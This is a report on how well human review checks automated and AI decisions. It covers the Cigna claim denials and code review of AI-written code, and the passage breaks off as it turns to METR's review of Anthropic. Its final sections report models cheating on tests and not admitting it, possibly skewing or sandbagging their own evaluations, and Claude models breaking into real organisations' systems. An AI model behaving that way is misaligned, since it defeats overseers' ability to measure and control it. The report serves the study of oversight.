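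### When does a decision count as automated?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends.

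In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a person make the final decision. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German company. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection, because the bank could say that an employee had decided and often could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

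This test is based on how much the system influences the decision, which is a better criterion than whether a person signed it. But the ruling concerned a probability calculated for one applicant. It is less clear whether a court would treat an LLM's summary of an applicant's file the same way, even if the official read nothing else.

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies automate decisions needed for a contract even where a person could have made them. The proposal is part of a separate package that still had to go through the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

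In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a new test, which has applied since February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act also allows most solely automated decisions if people can learn about them, contest them and ask for a human to intervene. British organisations therefore have less reason to appoint a token reviewer, but a wrong decision may stand unless the person affected complains.

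European regulators had already advised that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and must be carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An Amsterdam appeal court applied similar reasoning in 2023 when it found that Uber's human review of decisions to bar drivers accused of fraud was little more than symbolic, partly because the company had not shown what qualifications its reviewers had.

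### Is there evidence that reviewers can do this job?

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials may disagree with the algorithm, and others demand "meaningful" human input. Based on research into how people use algorithmic advice, Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect.

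He also argued that the policies can do harm, because the promise of a human reviewer makes a faulty tool look acceptable. Suppose an agency would accept an error rate of up to 2% from a tool used without review, but accepts a tool with a 4% error rate because a person will check its decisions. If the reviewer catches 30% of the errors, 28 wrong decisions get through in every 1,000, compared with 20 from a tool with a 2% error rate and no reviewer. It is hard to establish whether agencies behave like this, since few record what they would have done without a reviewer.

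Green's conclusion about people's abilities is probably too sweeping, since the dermatology physicians described earlier kept about two thirds of their right answers when the AI was wrong. But acceptance rates vary so much with the task that an agency can't assume its own reviewers will do as well. Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and get public, democratic approval for both before adopting the tool. This would be slow and expensive for minor uses, though it seems proportionate for a system that decides who gets benefits or bail.

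### 1.2 seconds per claim

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how the insurer Cigna handled this review. Cigna's PxDx system checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which the company considers the billed test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said doctors could "click and submit" 50 at a time, and former employees said they did so without opening patients' files.

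The reason seems to have been cost. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would add 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so if regulators had insisted on one, Cigna would probably have kept paying for the test.

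Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that the system cheaply identified claims the company had a right to deny. That is a reasonable defence if the list is right and the diagnosis code is enough to decide the claim. The risk is that the system denies claims that a reviewer would have approved after reading the patient's file. Cigna was unlikely to learn of these errors, because it expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

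Cigna called the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that patients have already had the treatment, and that 94% of the claims are paid automatically. Doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and most patients owe nothing extra after a denial. Cigna also says that the savings go to its clients, that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, and that they review the claims where the codes don't match.

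Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's figures. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, PxDx handled about five million claims in those two months and paid most of them quickly. But the 94% figure doesn't measure how carefully anyone examined the denied claims. The two accounts conflict on that point, since Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) describes the issue as whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that state law requires. On 31 March 2025, a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to decide whether some services were medically necessary but denied that PxDx was an "algorithm".

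The judge had dismissed the claims of three of the six named plaintiffs, and a fourth left in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Under the parties' proposed *Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they would argue until March 2027 over whether the remaining two can represent a wider class, and the trial would be on 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. As of that August filing, no court had decided whether Cigna's doctors really reviewed the claims.

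European law might not treat such a system as high-risk either. The AI Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but it doesn't clearly cover a private insurer's denial of claims. A fixed list of matching codes may not count as AI under the Act, whose definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output. Article 22 of the GDPR would be more useful to a patient because it doesn't depend on whether the system counts as AI.

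### Reviewers who catch some errors more than others

A reviewer who checks an AI's output may still catch errors unevenly. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands. Participants made a hypothetical decision about renewing teachers' contracts. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it.

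In the first experiment, 605 people followed the algorithm no more than the expert. A second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result. It also varied whether the teacher with the poor prediction appeared to belong to an ethnic minority. People were more likely to follow a negative prediction from either the algorithm or the expert when it matched a stereotype, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence.

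They then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and again found no special deference to algorithms. This time they found no selective adherence either, so their evidence for it comes from members of the public, not officials. They suggest that officials had become more alert after a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk model that used nationality. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the pattern in the second experiment might be less general than it looked.

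The experiments compared deference to an algorithm with deference to an expert. People can defer too much to both, so the results do not show that reviewers are good at resisting wrong advice. An organisation that replaces a trusted adviser with a trusted algorithm might see no change in its reviewers' behaviour and still accept many errors.

Selective adherence would be a serious problem for human oversight wherever it does occur. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 100 people from each of two groups as likely fraudsters. If reviewers correct 60 of the errors in one group but only 40 in the other, 40 people in the first group and 60 in the second remain wrongly flagged. The tool was equally inaccurate for both groups, so the difference comes entirely from the human review.

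### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who supervise automated systems can end up taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compares them to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, except that they protect the technology at their own expense.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel light showed only whether a signal had been sent to close it. The operators concluded it was shut, and much of the blame fell on them.

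A common argument is that people check outputs only when a named person has to answer for them, and some evidence supports this. Students in some of the earlier experiments made fewer errors when they were accountable for their decisions. Courts hold lawyers personally liable for false citations for the same reason, though this hasn't stopped lawyers from citing invented cases.

Both arguments can be right, depending on whether the reviewer can find the error. Under the earlier inequality, p × d × L > c, the analyst who checks contract summaries will do so once an error would cost her more than £312.50, assuming her check finds 80% of errors (d = 0.8). If she can't see the contracts, and reading the summary alone finds only 1% of errors, an error would have to cost her more than £25,000 before checking was worth her while. She would still miss 99 errors in 100, so making her liable would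 mostly determine who pays for them.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 gives some support to each side. An Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was streaming a television programme on her phone. US safety investigators thought she could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. But they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. The company had put one person alone in a car that mostly drove itself, and attention tends to lapse in that kind of job. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

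Liability would probably work better if it also applied to whoever designs the reviewer's job. At Cigna, the doctors' names appeared on the denial letters, but other people had built the list and the process. The patients sued the company rather than the doctors, so their claim is at least against those who could change how long a review takes.

### What a real review needs

A reviewer stops an error only by examining the case, recognising the error and refusing the output. Some errors slip through at each step, so

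errors stopped = cases examined × errors recognised × recognised errors refused

with each term as a share. If reviewers examine 90% of cases, recognise 70% of the errors in them and refuse 90% of those, they stop about 57% of all errors. If they examine only one case in ten, the figure falls to about 6%, however skilled they are. Five conditions follow from this, and the AI Act covers some of them better than others.

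| Condition | AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Cigna's process, as ProPublica described it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum | 1.2 seconds on average |
| Independent information | Help with interpreting the output; no general duty to consult other evidence | Patient file not opened |
| Competence | Required | Qualified doctors |
| Authority to refuse | Required | Doctors signed, but in batches |
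| Record of refusals | System logs for at least six months; no count of refusals | Monthly scorecards of cases handled |

Time is the easiest condition for an outsider to check. Spending five minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 70 doctors for those two months. At 1.2 seconds each, the denials took about 100 hours. An organisation that claims to review every case should be able to show that its staff have enough hours to do so.

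A reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the system. Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was what revealed his deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. Both denials carried a doctor's name and were still wrong, so adding another reviewer inside the same process may achieve little.

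Reviewers need skills that match the kind of error they are checking for, and those skills can fade once staff stop doing the work themselves. A doctor, for example, can judge whether a test was necessary but may not know whether the software matched the right codes.

Reviewers are less likely to refuse an output, even when they have the authority to, if refusing takes much more work than accepting. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants rejected fewer values, both right and wrong, when they had to type in a replacement. A reviewer who can accept an output with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse it faces a similar choice, and ranking reviewers by cases cleared adds to the pressure to accept. Asking for a short reason either way would reduce the difference in effort, though reviewers may soon learn to paste in a standard sentence.

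A record of refusals shows an organisation whether its reviewers ever disagree with the system. But a refusal rate of 1% could mean that the tool is excellent or that reviewers aren't checking its outputs. Suppose a second team rechecks a random sample against the original documents and finds that the tool is wrong in 5% of cases. In 1,000 cases there would be about 50 errors and only 10 refusals, so about 40 errors would get through even if every refusal was right. Reviewers can also lower accuracy by overruling good outputs, so the record should include how each refused case turned out.

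## When can an output not be checked, and is it ever reasonable to rely on it?

Human review works only if the reviewer can find the errors. Sometimes nobody can, or the search takes so long that the AI saves no time. An organisation then has to choose between relying on the output unchecked and doing without it.

### Why some outputs can't be checked

Checking an output can take as long as doing the work. Suppose a lawyer asks an LLM for every precedent that helps her client, and it lists 25. She can look those up in an afternoon and would discover any invented case. But to find out whether the LLM missed an important precedent, she would have to do the whole search herself. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, doubts that AI saves lawyers much, because its outputs need so much checking. In the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes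 to using AI* (2025), he hypothesises that the effort of verification will rise in step with any gain in efficiency. In Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner objects that Yuvaraj has no robust new evidence for this. The hypothesis is plausible for omissions but too broad, because many outputs are far easier to check than to produce. A school timetable without clashes may take days to devise and minutes to check, and a computer can check some mathematical proofs line by line.

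Other outputs can be checked only much later, or never. A bank that uses AI to predict who will repay a ten-year loan may wait ten years to learn whether a prediction was right. If it refuses the loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Its records will therefore show how many approvals went wrong but not how many refusals did. The bank could find out by lending to a small random share of the people the system would refuse, though it would lose money on some of them.

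The reasons for an output may also be hidden, either because the vendor keeps them secret, as SCHUFA did with its credit scores, or because the model is too complex for anyone to trace. An LLM can generate reasons on request, but they may not describe how it reached the answer. Hidden reasons do little harm when there is another way to check the output. A radiologist doesn't need to know why an AI marked a spot on a scan if a biopsy can show whether it is cancer, but a loan officer has no such test for a credit score.

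Sometimes a person could check any one output but not all of them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to compile a review of experiments on people working with generative AI. The agents screened 15,495 titles and abstracts, selected 2,403 papers to read in full and kept 420. At two minutes each, checking the screening decisions alone would take a person more than 500 hours. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage.

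Finally, the task may exceed the checker's ability. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that LLM suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. The gains shrank markedly when the LLM's answers were biased. The physicians who benefited most were probably also the least able to tell when the advice was wrong.

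Members of the public who ask a chatbot about the law have a similar problem. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 first-hand accounts, posted on Reddit, of using AI for legal problems. A minority of the writers compared answers from several models, and some asked other Reddit users before acting. Most accounts mentioned no checking, though some of the writers may have checked without saying so.

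### A reviewer can make things worse

Relying on an unchecked output can be reasonable if the alternatives, sometimes including human review, are worse. Suppose a system decides 10,000 insurance claims and gets 95% of them right. A reviewer who checks every decision corrects half of the system's 500 errors but mistakenly overrides 3% of its 9,500 right answers. She removes 250 errors and adds 285, so there are 35 more wrong decisions than there would have been without review.

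| | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| System alone | 9,500 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | +250 |
| Right answers she overrides | −285 |
| After review | 9,465 |

The insurer pays for 10,000 reviews, and accuracy falls from 95% to 94.65%. The reviewer agrees with 97% of the right answers, so she isn't especially careless. But right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a low rate of mistaken overrides can cancel out a high rate of corrections. If she behaved the same way with a system that was 80% accurate, she would raise accuracy to 87.6%. With a 99% accurate system, she would lower accuracy to about 96.5%, although in practice she might learn to override a better system less often.

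### Do real teams do worse than the AI alone?

A trial seems to show this happening among doctors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

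The physicians would apparently have done better by copying GPT-4's answers, but the trial doesn't show that they saw those answers and rejected them. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, while the physicians had no training in doing this and may have got worse answers. The scoring also gave points for listing the findings for and against each diagnosis, which probably favours GPT-4 because it doesn't run out of time. GPT-4's score came from three attempts at only six cases, so its estimated lead of 16 points over the physicians working without it could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

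Goh and colleagues warn against using LLMs for diagnosis without a doctor's oversight. Clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in each of the study's cases, whereas in a real clinic somebody has to get those facts from the patient.

Two larger syntheses suggest that the pattern is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The outcome depended heavily on whether people or AI did better alone, as in two tasks that the same experimenters ran with the same interface and an equally accurate AI.

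| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, reviewers help least on tasks beyond their ability, which are also the tasks where an organisation has most to gain from the AI.

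Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Their newer review, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, and its results from October 2026 are similar. People with AI scored about half a standard deviation higher than people alone, so the average result with AI was better than roughly 70% of the results without it. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored about a third of a standard deviation below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

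This second figure rests on only 171 of the review's 1,955 comparisons, and results varied a great deal between experiments. The benchmark is also rather harsh, because an organisation doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its AI will do better. Picking the higher of the two scores afterwards also overstates how good the winner is, since part of any high score is luck. Still, the gap looks too large to be entirely luck.

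A fall in performance isn't inevitable. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, so an insurer might ask its reviewer to judge only the evidence she understands. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 review and found that most of them left out ways to help people learn, such as telling them whether their decisions had been right. Teams that got this feedback did somewhat better, though the finding is tentative. AI explanations were associated with good results when people also got feedback and with poor results when they didn't. A loan officer who won't know for ten years whether she was right to overrule the system can't learn this way.

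The gap between AI and its potential reviewers has probably widened since Goh's trial. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO in the journal *Science*. MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents. For example, one questions the patient, another orders tests, and a third challenges the others' conclusions. The system started each simulated case with only the patient's first complaint, as a doctor would.

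IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the orchestrator correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, it scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that the language model GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the hard cases, so most of the orchestrator's lead came from the underlying model rather than from its coordination.

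The same article points out that specialists or whole teams would normally handle the hard cases, and none took part in the study. The comparison therefore doesn't show that hospitals should replace specialists, but it does suggest that a generalist would be a poor check on the system. MAI-DxO got about 51 of the 304 cases wrong, and a doctor who solves about a third of such cases herself would probably struggle to identify those 51 without also overruling many right answers. Where no specialist is available, the patient's realistic alternative may be the generalist's own diagnosis, which is much more likely to be wrong than the system's.

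### Evidence about the process

A doctor relies on a blood test result without repeating the analysis because the laboratory regularly tests its machines on samples with known values. An organisation can similarly rely on AI outputs if it has good evidence of how often the process that produces them goes wrong.

One way to get this evidence is to check a random sample thoroughly. Suppose an insurer picks 300 of its system's decisions at random, investigates each one from the original documents and finds no errors. If the system were wrong 1% of the time, each check would have a 99% chance of finding nothing, and the chance of 300 clean checks in a row would be

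0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9%. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely. The insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a shortcut, it can divide 3 by the number of clean checks, so 30 clean checks put the rate below about 10% and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%. If the insurer finds one error in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

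The accuracy of an estimated error rate depends far more on the size of the sample than on the number of outputs it comes from. The same 300 checks would do for 10,000 claims or a million, so sampling suits organisations with too many outputs to check individually. It is less consistently useful when outputs go unchecked for other reasons.

| Why the organisation can't check every output | What a random sample offers |
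|---|---|
| There are too many outputs | A good estimate of the error rate |
| Checking costs as much as the work | A good estimate, if staff do the sampled cases in full |
| The truth appears late or never | An estimate for old cases with a known outcome, which leaves out refused loans |
| The reasons are hidden | An estimate of how often the conclusions are right, but no reasons |
| The task exceeds the staff's ability | Nothing, unless outside experts or later events supply the right answers |

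The checks on *AutoAnalysis* show how little a small sample can establish. Even if the researchers had found no mistakes in the 30 screening decisions they checked, the error rate could have been almost 10%, or nearly 1,500 of the 15,495 records. *AutoAnalysis* calls these checks a sanity check and recommends larger, independent ones. An AI from a different model family also rechecked random samples and largely agreed with the first AI. But the paper warns that models from different families may make similar errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

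### When a clean sample misleads

The 1% limit holds only for outputs like those in the sample. Suppose the insurer takes its sample in spring, when the system is wrong 0.5% of the time. By autumn, a fifth of all claims concern a new product, on which the system is wrong 15% of the time. The overall error rate is now 3.4%, but the spring sample still looks reassuring. A vendor's update to the model can cause the same problem even if the claims don't change. The insurer would have to keep sampling and start again after each update.

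Clustered errors can also mislead an insurer, depending on how it picks its sample. Suppose a fault ruins every decision on one day in ten, and an auditor checks 100 decisions from each of three days. Those 300 checks give no more information than three would, because the decisions on any one day are all right or all wrong. The auditor has a 73% chance of picking three good days and finding no errors, although the system is wrong 10% of the time. Drawing the 300 decisions at random from the whole year would almost certainly reveal the fault.

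Even a random sample estimates only the average error rate, which can hide much higher rates in some groups. If 3% of claimants have two jobs, a system that is wrong in 0.9% of all cases might be wrong in 30% of theirs, and a sample of 300 would include only about nine of them. Robodebt's method was uneven in this way, working for people with steady earnings but failing many of those without. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that false statements in AI legal work are a foreseeable engineering risk, not random glitches. If that is right, an organisation could work out which kinds of request are most likely to go wrong and check more of those.

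A sample reveals less about the error rate when checkers miss errors. If they notice half of the errors they see, 300 checks without a detected error put the error rate below about 2%, instead of the 1% for checkers who notice every error. If they notice one in ten, the limit is about 10%. If they can't recognise the errors at all, every sample will look clean, however many errors the system makes.

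### What a low error rate leaves out

Even if the sampling is sound and the system is more accurate than the staff, one reason to hesitate before relying on it is that some errors are far worse than others. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 outputs gives almost no information about a disastrous error that happens once in 10,000, since ruling out that rate would take about 30,000 checks with no such error.

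A reviewer who lowers accuracy can also be worthwhile if some errors are much more severe than others. In the earlier example, the system made 500 errors in 10,000 claims. Suppose ten of them would cost £20,000 each, and every other error, including the reviewer's own, costs £100. Without review, the errors cost £249,000. If she corrects half of each kind, they cost £153,000, including her 285 mistakes. The insurer gains if each review costs less than £9.60. This assumes that she catches severe errors as often as minor ones and never makes a severe error herself, and the insurer would need to test both assumptions.

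People affected by a decision also have a claim to reasons. A woman whose benefit claim is refused by a system that is right 99% of the time can't tell from that figure whether her refusal is a mistake. If nobody can tell her why she was refused, she has nothing to contest, and the agency loses one of its best chances of learning about a mistake. Human officials don't always give their real reasons, but a claimant can dispute the reasons they give with evidence. An agency could let an unexplained score decide which files an inspector reads first, then require the inspector to justify any refusal without relying on the score. This would cost more than acting on the score directly, but the extra cost seems justified for a decision about somebody's income.

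The objection a single organisation will find hardest to answer is that many organisations may share the same errors. Suppose each of five banks wrongly refuses 2% of the people who would repay a loan. If the banks' mistakes were unrelated, the chance that all five would refuse the same one of these people would be about three in a billion. If all five use the same model and the same data, the chance is 2%. The real difference would be smaller, because loan officers see the same credit files and may share the same prejudices, so their mistakes are related too. But each bank would find a 2% error rate in its own checks either way, and could reasonably conclude that its system was good enough. Only somebody who compared refusals across the banks, such as a regulator, could discover that they were all turning away the same people.

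## How do software teams and AI companies check their models' work?

Software ought to be one of the easier places to catch an AI's mistakes. Tests on code can run in seconds, and teams usually record who wrote each change, who commented on it and when it went into the product. Most offices keep no such records, so researchers can count things in software that they can only guess at elsewhere, such as how often people accept AI output without comment.

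Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

### What tests catch and what they miss

A programmer might ask an AI agent, a system that can edit files and run programs by itself, to let staff share documents through a link. If the agent misspells the name of a function, the program crashes at the first test and the agent fixes it. But if the agent forgets to check whether the person opening the link works for the company, the program runs without errors and passes every test, unless someone thought to test opening the link as an outsider.

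The agent often writes the tests too, so if it misunderstood the request, its tests may confirm the misunderstanding. The captain of the *Royal Majesty* had a similar problem when he compared two displays fed by the same receiver. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted a solution every time, but only 44% of its solutions passed an independent check.

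Reviewers are supposed to catch what the tests miss. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces code review to the formal inspections of the 1970s, which had assigned roles, checklists and a meeting. These reportedly found up to 80% of errors before testing began. Teams later dropped the meetings, partly because studies showed that people found most faults while preparing alone. Today a colleague usually reads the changed lines on a web page and leaves comments when she has time.

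That lighter method becomes hard to sustain when writing is much faster than reading. Suppose a change takes three hours to write and one hour to review, so six hours of writing produces two hours of reviewing. If AI cuts the writing time to half an hour, the same six hours produces twelve hours of reviewing. Actual time savings are smaller than this, but Kamalı and colleagues cite evidence that AI-written changes also need more rounds of review than human ones.

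### How much of the code do people review?

Bodkin and colleagues counted reviews in 2,135 public code projects run by AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code in the later period as in the earlier one. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate on changes with no sign of AI, and to 36% on changes with traces of it.

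Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers write slightly more comments than before, spread over nearly three times as much code. The calculation is rough because one figure is a median across people and the others are pooled across changes, but it is consistent with reviewers working as hard as ever and having far more to read. AI code may also be wordier, or automated checks may catch small faults first, and either would lower the comment rate even if reviewers were just as careful.

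The share of changes that a second person reviewed held up better. It stayed at about 80% for changes with no sign of AI and was usually about eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of it. That gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Review rates were lowest for 42 accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of their changes, down from about half in early 2024, although the fall was smaller among projects active throughout.

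Two other studies of public projects found much less review, at least for some kinds of change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 changes written by AI agents. *On Autopilot?* (2026) separated changes made by AI alone from those a person made with AI.

| Changes | What people did |
|---|---|
| By AI agents (*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*) | Visibly took part in 16%; 61% had no recorded review at all |
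| By AI alone (*On Autopilot?*) | Nearly all drew a comment or review |
| By a person with AI, who owned a large part of the code (*On Autopilot?*) | Left no comment on 61% of merged changes |
| By a person with AI, who owned none of it (*On Autopilot?*) | Left no comment on 87% of merged changes |

The first two rows almost certainly cover different kinds of agent and project, so neither is a general rate. The last two are odd, because a newcomer's work would seem to need more scrutiny, but perhaps those changes were mostly small. A missing comment also doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since the person who asked for the code may have read it before submitting it.

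Evidence on speed also seems to conflict. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that accepted changes from agents were merged faster than accepted human ones in every month it covered. It also found that fewer projects now accept all their agents' changes unreviewed. By contrast, *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that bot-written changes reviewed by GitHub's automated reviewer were about 21% less likely to be merged at any given moment than changes without such a review. But the second study also counted changes still waiting, so both results could hold if teams quickly accept the agents' simple changes and leave the difficult ones open.

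Review counts can't show whether more faults reached users. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues in which review participation predicted the number of faults found after release, but that study concerned code that people wrote. A team can also have good reasons to leave some changes unread, such as a spelling correction in a help page. A team that reviews one change in five may be safer than one that reviews four in five, if it picks out the changes to code that handles payments and passwords.

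### Companies that build AI with AI

AI developers have a further reason to worry about code that nobody understood, because it may help train or test their next model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in a trained model can be hard to detect and expensive to remove, since the company may have to retrain it.

Anthropic says that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. In February the figure was under 1%, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a letter to the prime minister from the leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can do all three without understanding the result.

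The same letter reports that the average OpenAI researcher now directs agents to do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. If she spent her whole day checking that work, she would have about 80 minutes for each eight hours of it. These are the companies' own estimates, and the value of an agent's "day" is debatable, but even half as much work would be too much to read closely.

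The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code any more, and an Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore" (both quoted by Bodkin and colleagues). Two accounts don't show how common this is, but both people have the expertise to check the work and good reason to want it to be right. AISI's letter warns that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and the errors those systems miss could carry over into later models.

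### When a model helps to test itself

Developers also use models to build and run tests of what a model can do. Anthropic published a system card, or safety document, with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In it, the company disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. The company also acknowledged that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could influence the tests meant to measure it.

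Other companies do similar things. The evaluation group METR studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Google's uses of AI included building evaluation frameworks, according to a summary of that report, SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?*

Anthropic also uses models to grade tests. A passage from the Opus 4.6 card in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes how the company checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. It had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts. If the grader found no underperformance in such a sample, the rule of thumb from the previous part of this report would put the rate below about 0.3%. But that holds only if the grader can recognise underperformance, and a model closely related to the one being tested might fail to.

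A model working on the test software might introduce an ordinary bug that makes a dangerous ability look absent. If staff accept the result because it looks plausible, that is overreliance. The model might instead skew the test to get a better score, which is misbehaviour. Careful checking helps against both, and it would be needed even if models never misbehaved, because they would still make mistakes.

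Models misbehave during tests often enough that staff can't accept a good score without checking it. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of solving it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked. Teams therefore can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated, just as the lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real couldn't rely on its answer.

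### The break-ins that a search missed

Both problems arose in incidents that Anthropic describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The company judged the models' behaviour misaligned.

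Overreliance may have played a part when Anthropic later looked for such cases. It used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search made an omission error by missing a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January. Without METR's request, Anthropic might have found the fourth case much later or not at all.

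Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Reviewing the 9.2 million by hand would have taken more than 80 working years at one minute each.

Finding all four again is some evidence that the method works. But a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and staff who knew about those cases may have designed the search with them in mind. Planting made-up incidents among the transcripts would have been a stronger test, provided whoever designed the search did not know what they looked like.

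### What METR concluded about Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low. It included Claude's own review of the risk assessment. METR then reviewed two parts of the report.

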